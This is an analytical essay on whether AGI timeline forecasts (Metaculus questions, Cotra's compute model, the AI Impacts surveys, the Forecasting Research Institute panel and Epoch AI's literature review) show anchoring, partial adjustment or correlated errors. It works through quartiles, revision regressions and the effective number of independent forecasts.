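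The common claim that the Metaculus date for AGI was fifty years away in 2020 and five years away by the mid-2020s fits only the general question. That question did not exist until late August 2020, when a date fifty years away would have been about 2070. Its median in February 2025 was April 2030, about five years away. The weak date was about 30 years away in early 2020 and 15 years away by February 2021. Comparing the fifty-year figure with the current weak date mixes forecasts of two different events.

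Neither series suggests that forecasters anchored on Cotra's dates. In February 2021, five months after she posted her draft, the weak date was 14 years earlier than her median of 2050. In 2022, the general date was seven years later than that median. Within about a year it moved to the early 2030s, passing both 2050 and her revised date of 2040. If forecasters had anchored on either of her dates, the general date should have moved more slowly near it. The snapshots are too far apart to rule out a short pause, and the Metaculus questions cover different events from hers, but any influence from her report was too weak to keep the general date near either of her dates.

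### A falling line or a single step

In a comment on Chris_Leong's post, Gabe M fitted a straight line to the past forecasts on the general question. The predicted year had fallen by 5.5 years for every year that passed. If that trend continued, the forecast on 9 October 2025 would be that AGI arrives that same day. Gabe M also fitted a line to just the forecasts from 2022 onwards, which fell by 16 years per year and moved the projected date to 31 October 2023.

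Both days passed, and at the end of October 2025 the crowd's median was June 2033. The first line was already a poor fit when Gabe M drew it. Working back from October 2025 at 5.5 years per year puts the line at about 2040 in March 2023, when the crowd's median was actually about 2033.

The writer Gwern saw an upside-down V in the same chart, with the date drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping sharply from about December. This puzzled Gwern, because much research in 2021 had shown that larger models worked better, and the most striking new systems, such as PaLM and DALL-E 2, came after February 2022. Another commenter, dsj, saw a slow upward trend, then one steep step in early 2022 and little movement after it. In dsj's view, the data were too noisy to place the break in a particular month, and the choice of model to fit to them could predetermine the conclusion.

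These readings have opposite implications for anchoring. Partial adjustment would produce a steadily falling line, and a forecaster who had noticed it in 2022 could have moved straight to a much earlier date. Efficient forecasters would produce a single step after one large piece of news, and waiting could explain the slow rise before it. The two dates from 2023 suggest that most of the fall was over by that spring, which favours a step, or a short steep slope, over a decline lasting years.

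The snapshots of the weak question also allow a rough version of Nordhaus's test. Across the snapshots from early 2020, February 2021, 2022, later in 2023, August 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, the successive revisions to the forecast date were −14, +6.8, −16.8, +1.3, +1.3 and −1.0 years. Regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope of about −0.6, with a standard error of about 0.35. Subtracting elapsed time from the revisions barely changes this result.

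Partial adjustment would make the slope positive. A negative slope suggests that the crowd overshoots and then corrects itself, but with only five pairs of revisions, the true slope could plausibly be zero. Snapshots a year or more apart can't show whether the crowd takes three months to absorb news, but the more detailed history that Gabe M plotted might.

A gradual shift in the median would still not prove that individual forecasters had anchored. If some revisit the question every week and others once a year, the median will shift gradually after news, even if each person fully updates their forecast when they return.

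### The drift to later dates

Between 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, the weak date moved 16 months later. On the constant-hazard model, the passage of time would account for only about 11 of those months. The remaining five or so may reflect growing pessimism among forecasters about AI progress.

The published quartiles suggest the opposite. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would arrive before 9 January 2026, little more than four months away. A constant hazard rate with the same median would have implied only about 14%. When January passed without a qualifying system, that probability had to move to later dates.

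The size of the effect follows from the quartiles. If the probability is spread evenly between them, about 36% of the August forecast lay before 26 July 2026. Removing it leaves 64%. Half of that is 32%, so the new median belongs at the old forecast's 68% point:

36% + 64%/2 = 68%

The cumulative probability in the August forecast reached 68% in about July 2029, 27 months after the median. If the probability declines in later years, as a lognormal curve fitted to the quartiles implies, the shift is about 25 months. The same calculation can be applied to two periods on the general question.

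| Question and period | Actual shift | Shift expected from waiting alone |
|---|---|---|
| General, February to August 2025 | 27 months later | 9 to 14 months later |
| General, August 2025 to July 2026 | 3 months later | 17 to 24 months later |
| Weak, August 2025 to July 2026 | 16 months later | 25 to 27 months later |

Only the first of these shifts is larger than would be expected just from time passing without AGI. In the other two, the dates moved later by less than the crowd's earlier forecast implied they should. Either forecasters saw news that made them expect faster progress, or many of them never removed the probability they had placed on dates that had since passed. The second explanation would be a form of partial adjustment, caused as much by neglecting old forecasts as by attachment to a number.

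Part of the drift was also a return to earlier levels. A copy of the Metaculus page that shows 1,523 forecasters, and so dates from before July 2025, gives the weak date as October 2027. The date had already moved back and forth before it reached a low of April 2027 the following summer.

By late October 2026 most of the drift had disappeared. In three months the weak date moved almost a year earlier and the general date about 23 months earlier. Real news about AI progress is a likely cause. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had expected slower progress than occurred, and that those who had expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies. His review doesn't cover Metaculus users' reasoning, but if they were correcting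 the same error, their forecasts would have moved in this direction.

### New forecasters and old forecasts

New forecasters can move the median date even if no one changes their mind. In spring 2022, as the date on one of the AGI questions fell by about six years to 2036, the number of forecasters on it rose from 284 to 354 in a month. With weights of e^√n, where n counts forecasts from oldest to newest, those 70 newcomers would have held about 87% of the weight if no earlier forecaster had updated. The median would have fallen whether they joined because new research had impressed them or because alarmed posts about that research had attracted people who already expected AGI soon.

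New forecasters may also have moved the median in the first half of 2025. Between February and August, the general question gained 242 forecasters (16%), and its median date moved later by over a year more than the passage of time can explain. If the newcomers were a broader public, less interested in AI than the early users, they alone could have caused the extra shift. But existing forecasters could also have caused it by revising their forecasts after disappointing news. With individual forecast histories, a researcher could distinguish these explanations by recalculating the median using only the people who had answered by February.

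Newcomers could explain the fall between July and October 2026, though less obviously. The rounded forecaster totals stayed at about 1,800 and 1,900, but rounding could hide several dozen new people on each question, and that many recent forecasts carry a lot of weight.

In the October 2026 copy, the lower quartile of the weak question was 23 September 2026, a month in the past, although the question was still open. Some of the probability on dates already past probably comes from people who have not updated their forecasts in years.

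But a past date is not always a mistake on this question. The answer will be the day somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges accept it much later. A forecaster who thinks an existing system could already pass the four tests can reasonably put some probability on past dates. Metaculus accepts a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, so the question may still be open only because nobody has made the effort to meet them.

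### What forecasters think the questions require

The tests are specific enough that a forecaster's date can depend on one of them. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a trader betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025 cited the video game and the requirement for a unified system. Someone who thinks AI companies have no interest in training their best model on an old Atari game will give a late date, however fast AI improves. If they later decide a company would do it for publicity, their date could move years earlier even though their view of AI hasn't changed.

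Metaculus can also change an open question. Its policy is to consider fairness to people who have already answered, so it is most willing to clarify a question that is new or contradicts itself. The general question opened in 2020, but its text in March 2026 describes the model car as "circa-2021", which suggests a later edit. A careful test for anchoring would have to track changes in the criteria as well as changes in the forecast dates.

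Forecasters also seem to answer related questions separately. In March 2023 a commenter under Chris_Leong's post noticed that Metaculus forecasts put superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI, or around 2029, but the first general AI system in about 2033. The commenter argued that superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI. In October 2026 the forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28.1 months, which puts superintelligence in January 2030, still ten months before the date for general AI. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, but a crowd working from one coherent model would probably not produce this order. People without such a model have more reason to use the displayed date as a guide.

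### Whether the visible median attracts forecasts

When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while because, it says, the first predictions might "ground" or bias later ones. Users can also choose to hide the community prediction permanently, and some have asked for it to be hidden by default so that they can practise without anchoring on it.

Metaculus probably hid the community prediction on these questions for only a short time. It lists a special scoring time two days after each question opened, which is usually when the community prediction appears. If that was true here, nearly all of the 1,800 or more people who answered could see the community prediction before they did so.

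The help text on the original page for the weak question encouraged people to compare their forecast with the community's. It included a question for outliers, "might there be something you're overlooking that others have seen?", but also suggested that they might instead have special insight. A person who moves closer to the crowd after reading this is deferring to it, and may be right to, since the community prediction is often better than any individual's.

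Metaculus' scoring gives some forecasters another reason to stay close to the community prediction. Someone who always copied it would earn a good score for accuracy against the site's impartial baseline. The incentive is weaker for the AGI questions, because forecasters receive no score until a question resolves.

If the displayed median strongly influenced forecasters, it would still move toward their actual beliefs, but more slowly. Suppose the displayed date is 2042 and a group of new forecasters believes 2028 but moves only halfway there, answering 2035. Once the display reaches 2035, the next group with the same belief answers 2031.5, and the one after that 2029.75. The rapid drop of 2022 and early 2023 doesn't obviously consist of shrinking steps like these, so a strong pull of this kind is unlikely, though a weak one would be hard to detect.

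Evidence from other Metaculus questions suggests that forecasters copy the median only to a limited extent. On yes-or-no questions with horizons of less than a year, the middle half of the forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points after four people had answered and about 21 points after 32 had. Copying the median should have narrowed that range. These questions also passed a simple revision test, since the direction of one change in the median did not predict the direction of the next. However, forecasters did choose the current median unusually often, even allowing for their preference for multiples of five.

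Forecasts of AI dates may be more vulnerable to anchoring, because forecasters have less data and won't learn the result soon. No known experiment has randomly shown or hidden the crowd's median from people making these forecasts, and the analysis of short-range questions included no such forecasts.

Forecasters' own comments provide little evidence about anchoring. In the discussion under Chris_Leong's post, nobody named Cotra's report or an earlier Metaculus date as the starting point for their own forecast. One commenter disagreed that the crowd should have updated sooner, arguing that most people could not tell real progress from hype until they could use the new models themselves. By this account, the forecasters responded promptly to evidence they had only just received.

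The clearest use of a Metaculus date as a reference point is on Manifold, where the creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the community prediction at the time, which was 18 October 2025. That median implied a probability above 50% that weak AGI would arrive by the market's deadline. Traders knew the date but later put the probability at only 29%, although their market also required industry experts to agree that the system qualified. A second Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the criteria of Metaculus's general question and had an expected date in 2036. An expected date is an average, which a few very late forecasts can pull above the median, so it can't be compared directly with the Metaculus figure.

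Metaculus could measure the effect by hiding the community prediction from a random half of people opening either question for the first time, then comparing the dates the two groups submit. It already has a setting that hides the prediction, and the questions still attract new forecasters every month.

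## Expert surveys and reviews that also arrive near 2050

Surveys of AI researchers have repeatedly produced mid-century dates too. Four of the best-known surveys took place before 2020, when neither the Cotra forecast nor the Metaculus forecast existed, so their respondents could not have borrowed the date from either one.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a survey in 2018, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran another in 2019. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, repeated her survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news article from the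 Hungarian outlet Portfolio, compared them with the earlier rounds.

| Survey | Year asked | Event | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | A machine can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | AI can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do | 2068 | 50 |
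| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machines beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Same as 2016 | 2042 | 18 |

The definitions probably account for part of the spread. Müller and Bostrom described the least demanding event and got the earliest date of the first four surveys. Gruetzemacher's respondents put AI that can do 90% of paid tasks at about 2043, 25 years before their date for 99%.

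Metaculus and a team in the 2022 tournament both quoted survey dates, so any influence may well have run from the surveys to the later forecasters.

### How the researchers' dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* pointed out that the wait had become about eight years shorter, since six years had passed. On the constant-hazard model, researchers who had learned only that AI hadn't arrived would have moved to 2067, so the small change in date is weaker evidence of respondents repeating an old answer than it looks.

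AI Impacts could report 2059 even if none of the surveyed researchers had that year in mind. It asked each researcher for several points on a probability distribution, fitted a smooth curve to them, and combined the curves to find when the probability reached 50%. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a result of 36.6 years, which is about 2059. A researcher who copied a published date would affect this number only through the fitted curve.

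The date then moved 12 years earlier in one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the obvious explanation is that respondents were reacting to the same new evidence. But AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778, so some of the change could have come from the new respondents. By the end of 2024 the date was earlier than 2050 and close to Cotra's revised median of 2040, though the researchers and Cotra were forecasting different events.

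A smaller forecast in the same surveys looks more like partial adjustment. In 2022 researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they expected it in about 2025, although the best systems could arguably do it already. If the correct answer was 2023, the crowd closed only half of the gap:

2027 + 0.5 × (2023 − 2027) = 2025

But most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022, so they can't have been anchored on their own earlier answers. They may not have tried the newest systems, or may have interpreted the task more strictly than the people who later judged that AI had achieved it.

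We can't infer what AI experts in general believe from the shift to earlier dates or from its size. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. Portfolio noted that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who choose a career in AI research may also be unusually optimistic about it, which would make the surveys' dates too early.

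### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys also contain a second set of dates, which are far from 2050. The dates above come from participants who were asked about every task. The second set comes from participants who were asked about the full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

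| Year asked | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations should be close together. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ so much. Some respondents may have thought that people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do the work better. But both questions asked what machines could do, whether or not anybody would use them.

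If most researchers had remembered 2050 as the year for advanced AI, the change of wording should have mattered much less. The medians in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also suggest that many respondents had no particular year in mind. For the full automation of labour, the medians were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance, which are the round numbers people choose when they have only a rough idea.

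The surveys seem to agree with Cotra partly because people usually quote the dates from the question about tasks, not the one about occupations. AI Impacts described its 2022 summary as "biasedly not including" the occupations question, which had produced much later dates in 2016. In the pooled answers to both 2023 questions, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. If the experts had copied a single famous median, those probabilities would have been much closer to 50%.

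### The 2026 panel and its condition

The most recent large survey gave 2050 exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did.

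In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that agreement came, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047. For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

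A reader could easily miss the condition because the heading above the result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the approximate unconditional probability.

| By the year | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts therefore gave only about a 40% probability by 2050, and their overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying two medians. An exact figure would require multiplying each panelist's two answers first and then taking the median, which can give a different result.

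Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a probability of almost 80% by 2100. In the panel's format, her conditional median is therefore the year in which her overall probability reaches about 40%, which was around 2047. The superforecasters' conditional median was also 2047, although they answered six years later about a different event. With so many possible definitions and conditions, matches like this will occur by chance.

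Some panelists surely knew of earlier forecasts. In its first waves the panel included 119 people working on AI policy, some of them at Epoch AI. Panelists also wrote reasons for their answers, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons to describe the mechanisms that panelists thought would make AI progress fast or slow. That analysis doesn't address where panelists' dates came from. To look for deference, a researcher could search the reasons for mentions of Cotra, Metaculus and earlier survey medians, then compare the dates of panelists who mentioned them with those of panelists who didn't. This method would miss anchoring that panelists didn't notice.

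The panelists' answers varied widely. Murphy and colleagues attributed roughly half of the variation across all questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less. The experts would have disagreed less if many of them had copied the same number, but most of the panel's questions have no number as famous as those for AGI dates, so the result is only indirect evidence about AGI dates.

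The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to check for slow adjustment. When the survey opened, the best AI system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The figure would have been about 6.4 hours at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using that April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

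Panelists may have stayed too close to the current record or extended an older, slower trend. Either way, their next answer doesn't fit well with the first. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, which would require the doubling time to lengthen to about two and a half years or more after 2026. The experts seem to have answered each question separately, like the Metaculus forecasters who put superintelligence before general AI.

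The panel can also show how the same people revise their forecasts, which most surveys can't. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These changes can't be due to new participants, but small revisions could reflect either modest news or reluctance to change an earlier answer.

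### Epoch AI's review and the weights it used

Readers who see several forecasts in one review may count them as separate pieces of evidence. Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) compared five models and five judgement-based forecasts. Eight staff members weighted each one by how much they trusted it.

The models' medians ranged from 2052 to after 3000. Cotra's was the earliest, and a model of when computers could emulate a whole human brain had a median of 2064. The other three, all with medians after 2100, took what Epoch called an outside view, relying on broad historical patterns instead of detailed trends in computing and algorithms. Even with half the total weight on Cotra's model, the weighted average had a median of 2089.

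The judgement-based forecasts were much closer together, with a weighted median of 2045.

| Forecast | Average weight | Median | Possible link to the other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 | Its members had moved towards models based on detailed AI trends |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 2039 | Its users could read the other forecasts |
| Cotra, 2022 | 0.17 | 2040 | She was revising the forecast from her own model |
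| Karnofsky, 2021 | 0.12 | 2060 | He drew on several models, including Cotra's |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 2059 | None known |

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight members forecast when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% with access to experts. Their January 2023 forecasts gave much earlier dates than their September 2022 ones. According to Epoch AI, a large factor was an overall shift from outside-view models to inside-view models, which are built on detailed trends in AI.

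Samotsvety changed its method, which is evidence that the team was not simply attached to its earlier date. But Epoch's staff found Cotra's model the most compelling inside-view model at the time, and Samotsvety's members may have agreed. If they did, their 2043 date and Cotra's 2040 date partly depend on the same reasoning. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between Samotsvety's two forecasts, which could have moved the team's dates regardless of Cotra's model.

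Cotra and Karnofsky both used Cotra's model, and their forecasts together had 29% of the weight among the judgement-based forecasts. If Samotsvety's shift also relied on that model, the share of the weight connected to it rises to 69%. Only the AI Impacts survey, with 8%, has no visible connection to the others. Epoch recognised that people might already have used the models to form their judgements, so it limited the double counting by averaging models and judgements separately. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the review, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, still wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were.

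Epoch noticed that staff who gave more weight to Cotra's model also tended to give more weight to her personal forecast. Across the eight respondents, the correlation between the two weights was about 0.6, though it falls to about 0.3 without the respondent who gave the most weight to both. Deferring this way is reasonable, because a person who trusts a model has some reason to trust its author, but it counts a single judgement about Cotra twice.

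### How many independent forecasts there are

The effective number of independent forecasts measures how much such overlap matters. Suppose n forecasts are equally reliable and each pair has errors with correlation r. If each forecast has an error variance of V, the variance of their average is:

V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent forecasts would have a variance of V/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be just as informative:

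m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent forecasters, so adding more soon stops helping. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would be equivalent to about ten independent ones. A large sample measures researchers' opinions precisely, but it can't remove an error that most of them share.

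Epoch's five judgement-based medians average about 2048, with a standard deviation of about 10 years. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 5 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 11 years, for two reasons. The five forecasts would carry only as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and the spread between them would understate the uncertainty in each, because shared errors don't add to the spread. Forecasts that agree can therefore look more precise as a group than they are.

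Nobody can measure r for AGI dates yet, because AGI hasn't arrived and the forecasts' errors are unknown. Similar dates don't establish that r is high, since forecasters can agree because they are all correct. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, another comparison of published forecasts, finds that common assumptions about scaling influence many of them. If those assumptions are wrong, forecasters who rely on them will err in the same direction, even if they never read one another. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could fail for different reasons, as a survey and a model of computing costs might.

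Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared dates, because forecasters are less likely to make the same mistake independently. In the 2022 tournament, one team's forecasters made the same mistake about hardware prices because they had used the same old article. Epoch's review contains a figure that could reveal copying in a similar way. To fill a gap in its table, Epoch fitted a curve to Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The curve gave him a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2030, although he had said only that the chance was above 10% by 2036. Epoch warned that the fit would miss important parts of his view. Anyone who attributes the 24% to Karnofsky has almost certainly taken it from Epoch's table.

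### Many revisions after one report

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts and forecasters, found that every group had moved its AGI forecasts earlier in recent years. It considered none of the forecasts especially reliable.

A much faster shift followed a METR report on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo was among those who responded with alarm, writing that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all.

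In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many people were making up for earlier failures to update. He thought AI companies had said enough about their internal progress to justify much of the change months earlier. He was in effect accusing these people of partial adjustment, which would be fair if outsiders had good reason to believe the companies. If they didn't, it was sensible to wait for METR.

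Most people who revised their dates could not check the main evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. They had to defer to the four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at the company. The forecasters also belong to what Mother Jones calls a "small world". Cotra works for METR and is married to Christiano, who made some of the most alarming new predictions. Ten new forecasts based on the METR report may contain separate judgements about what faster research will lead to, but they all rely on the same measurement of how fast it has become.
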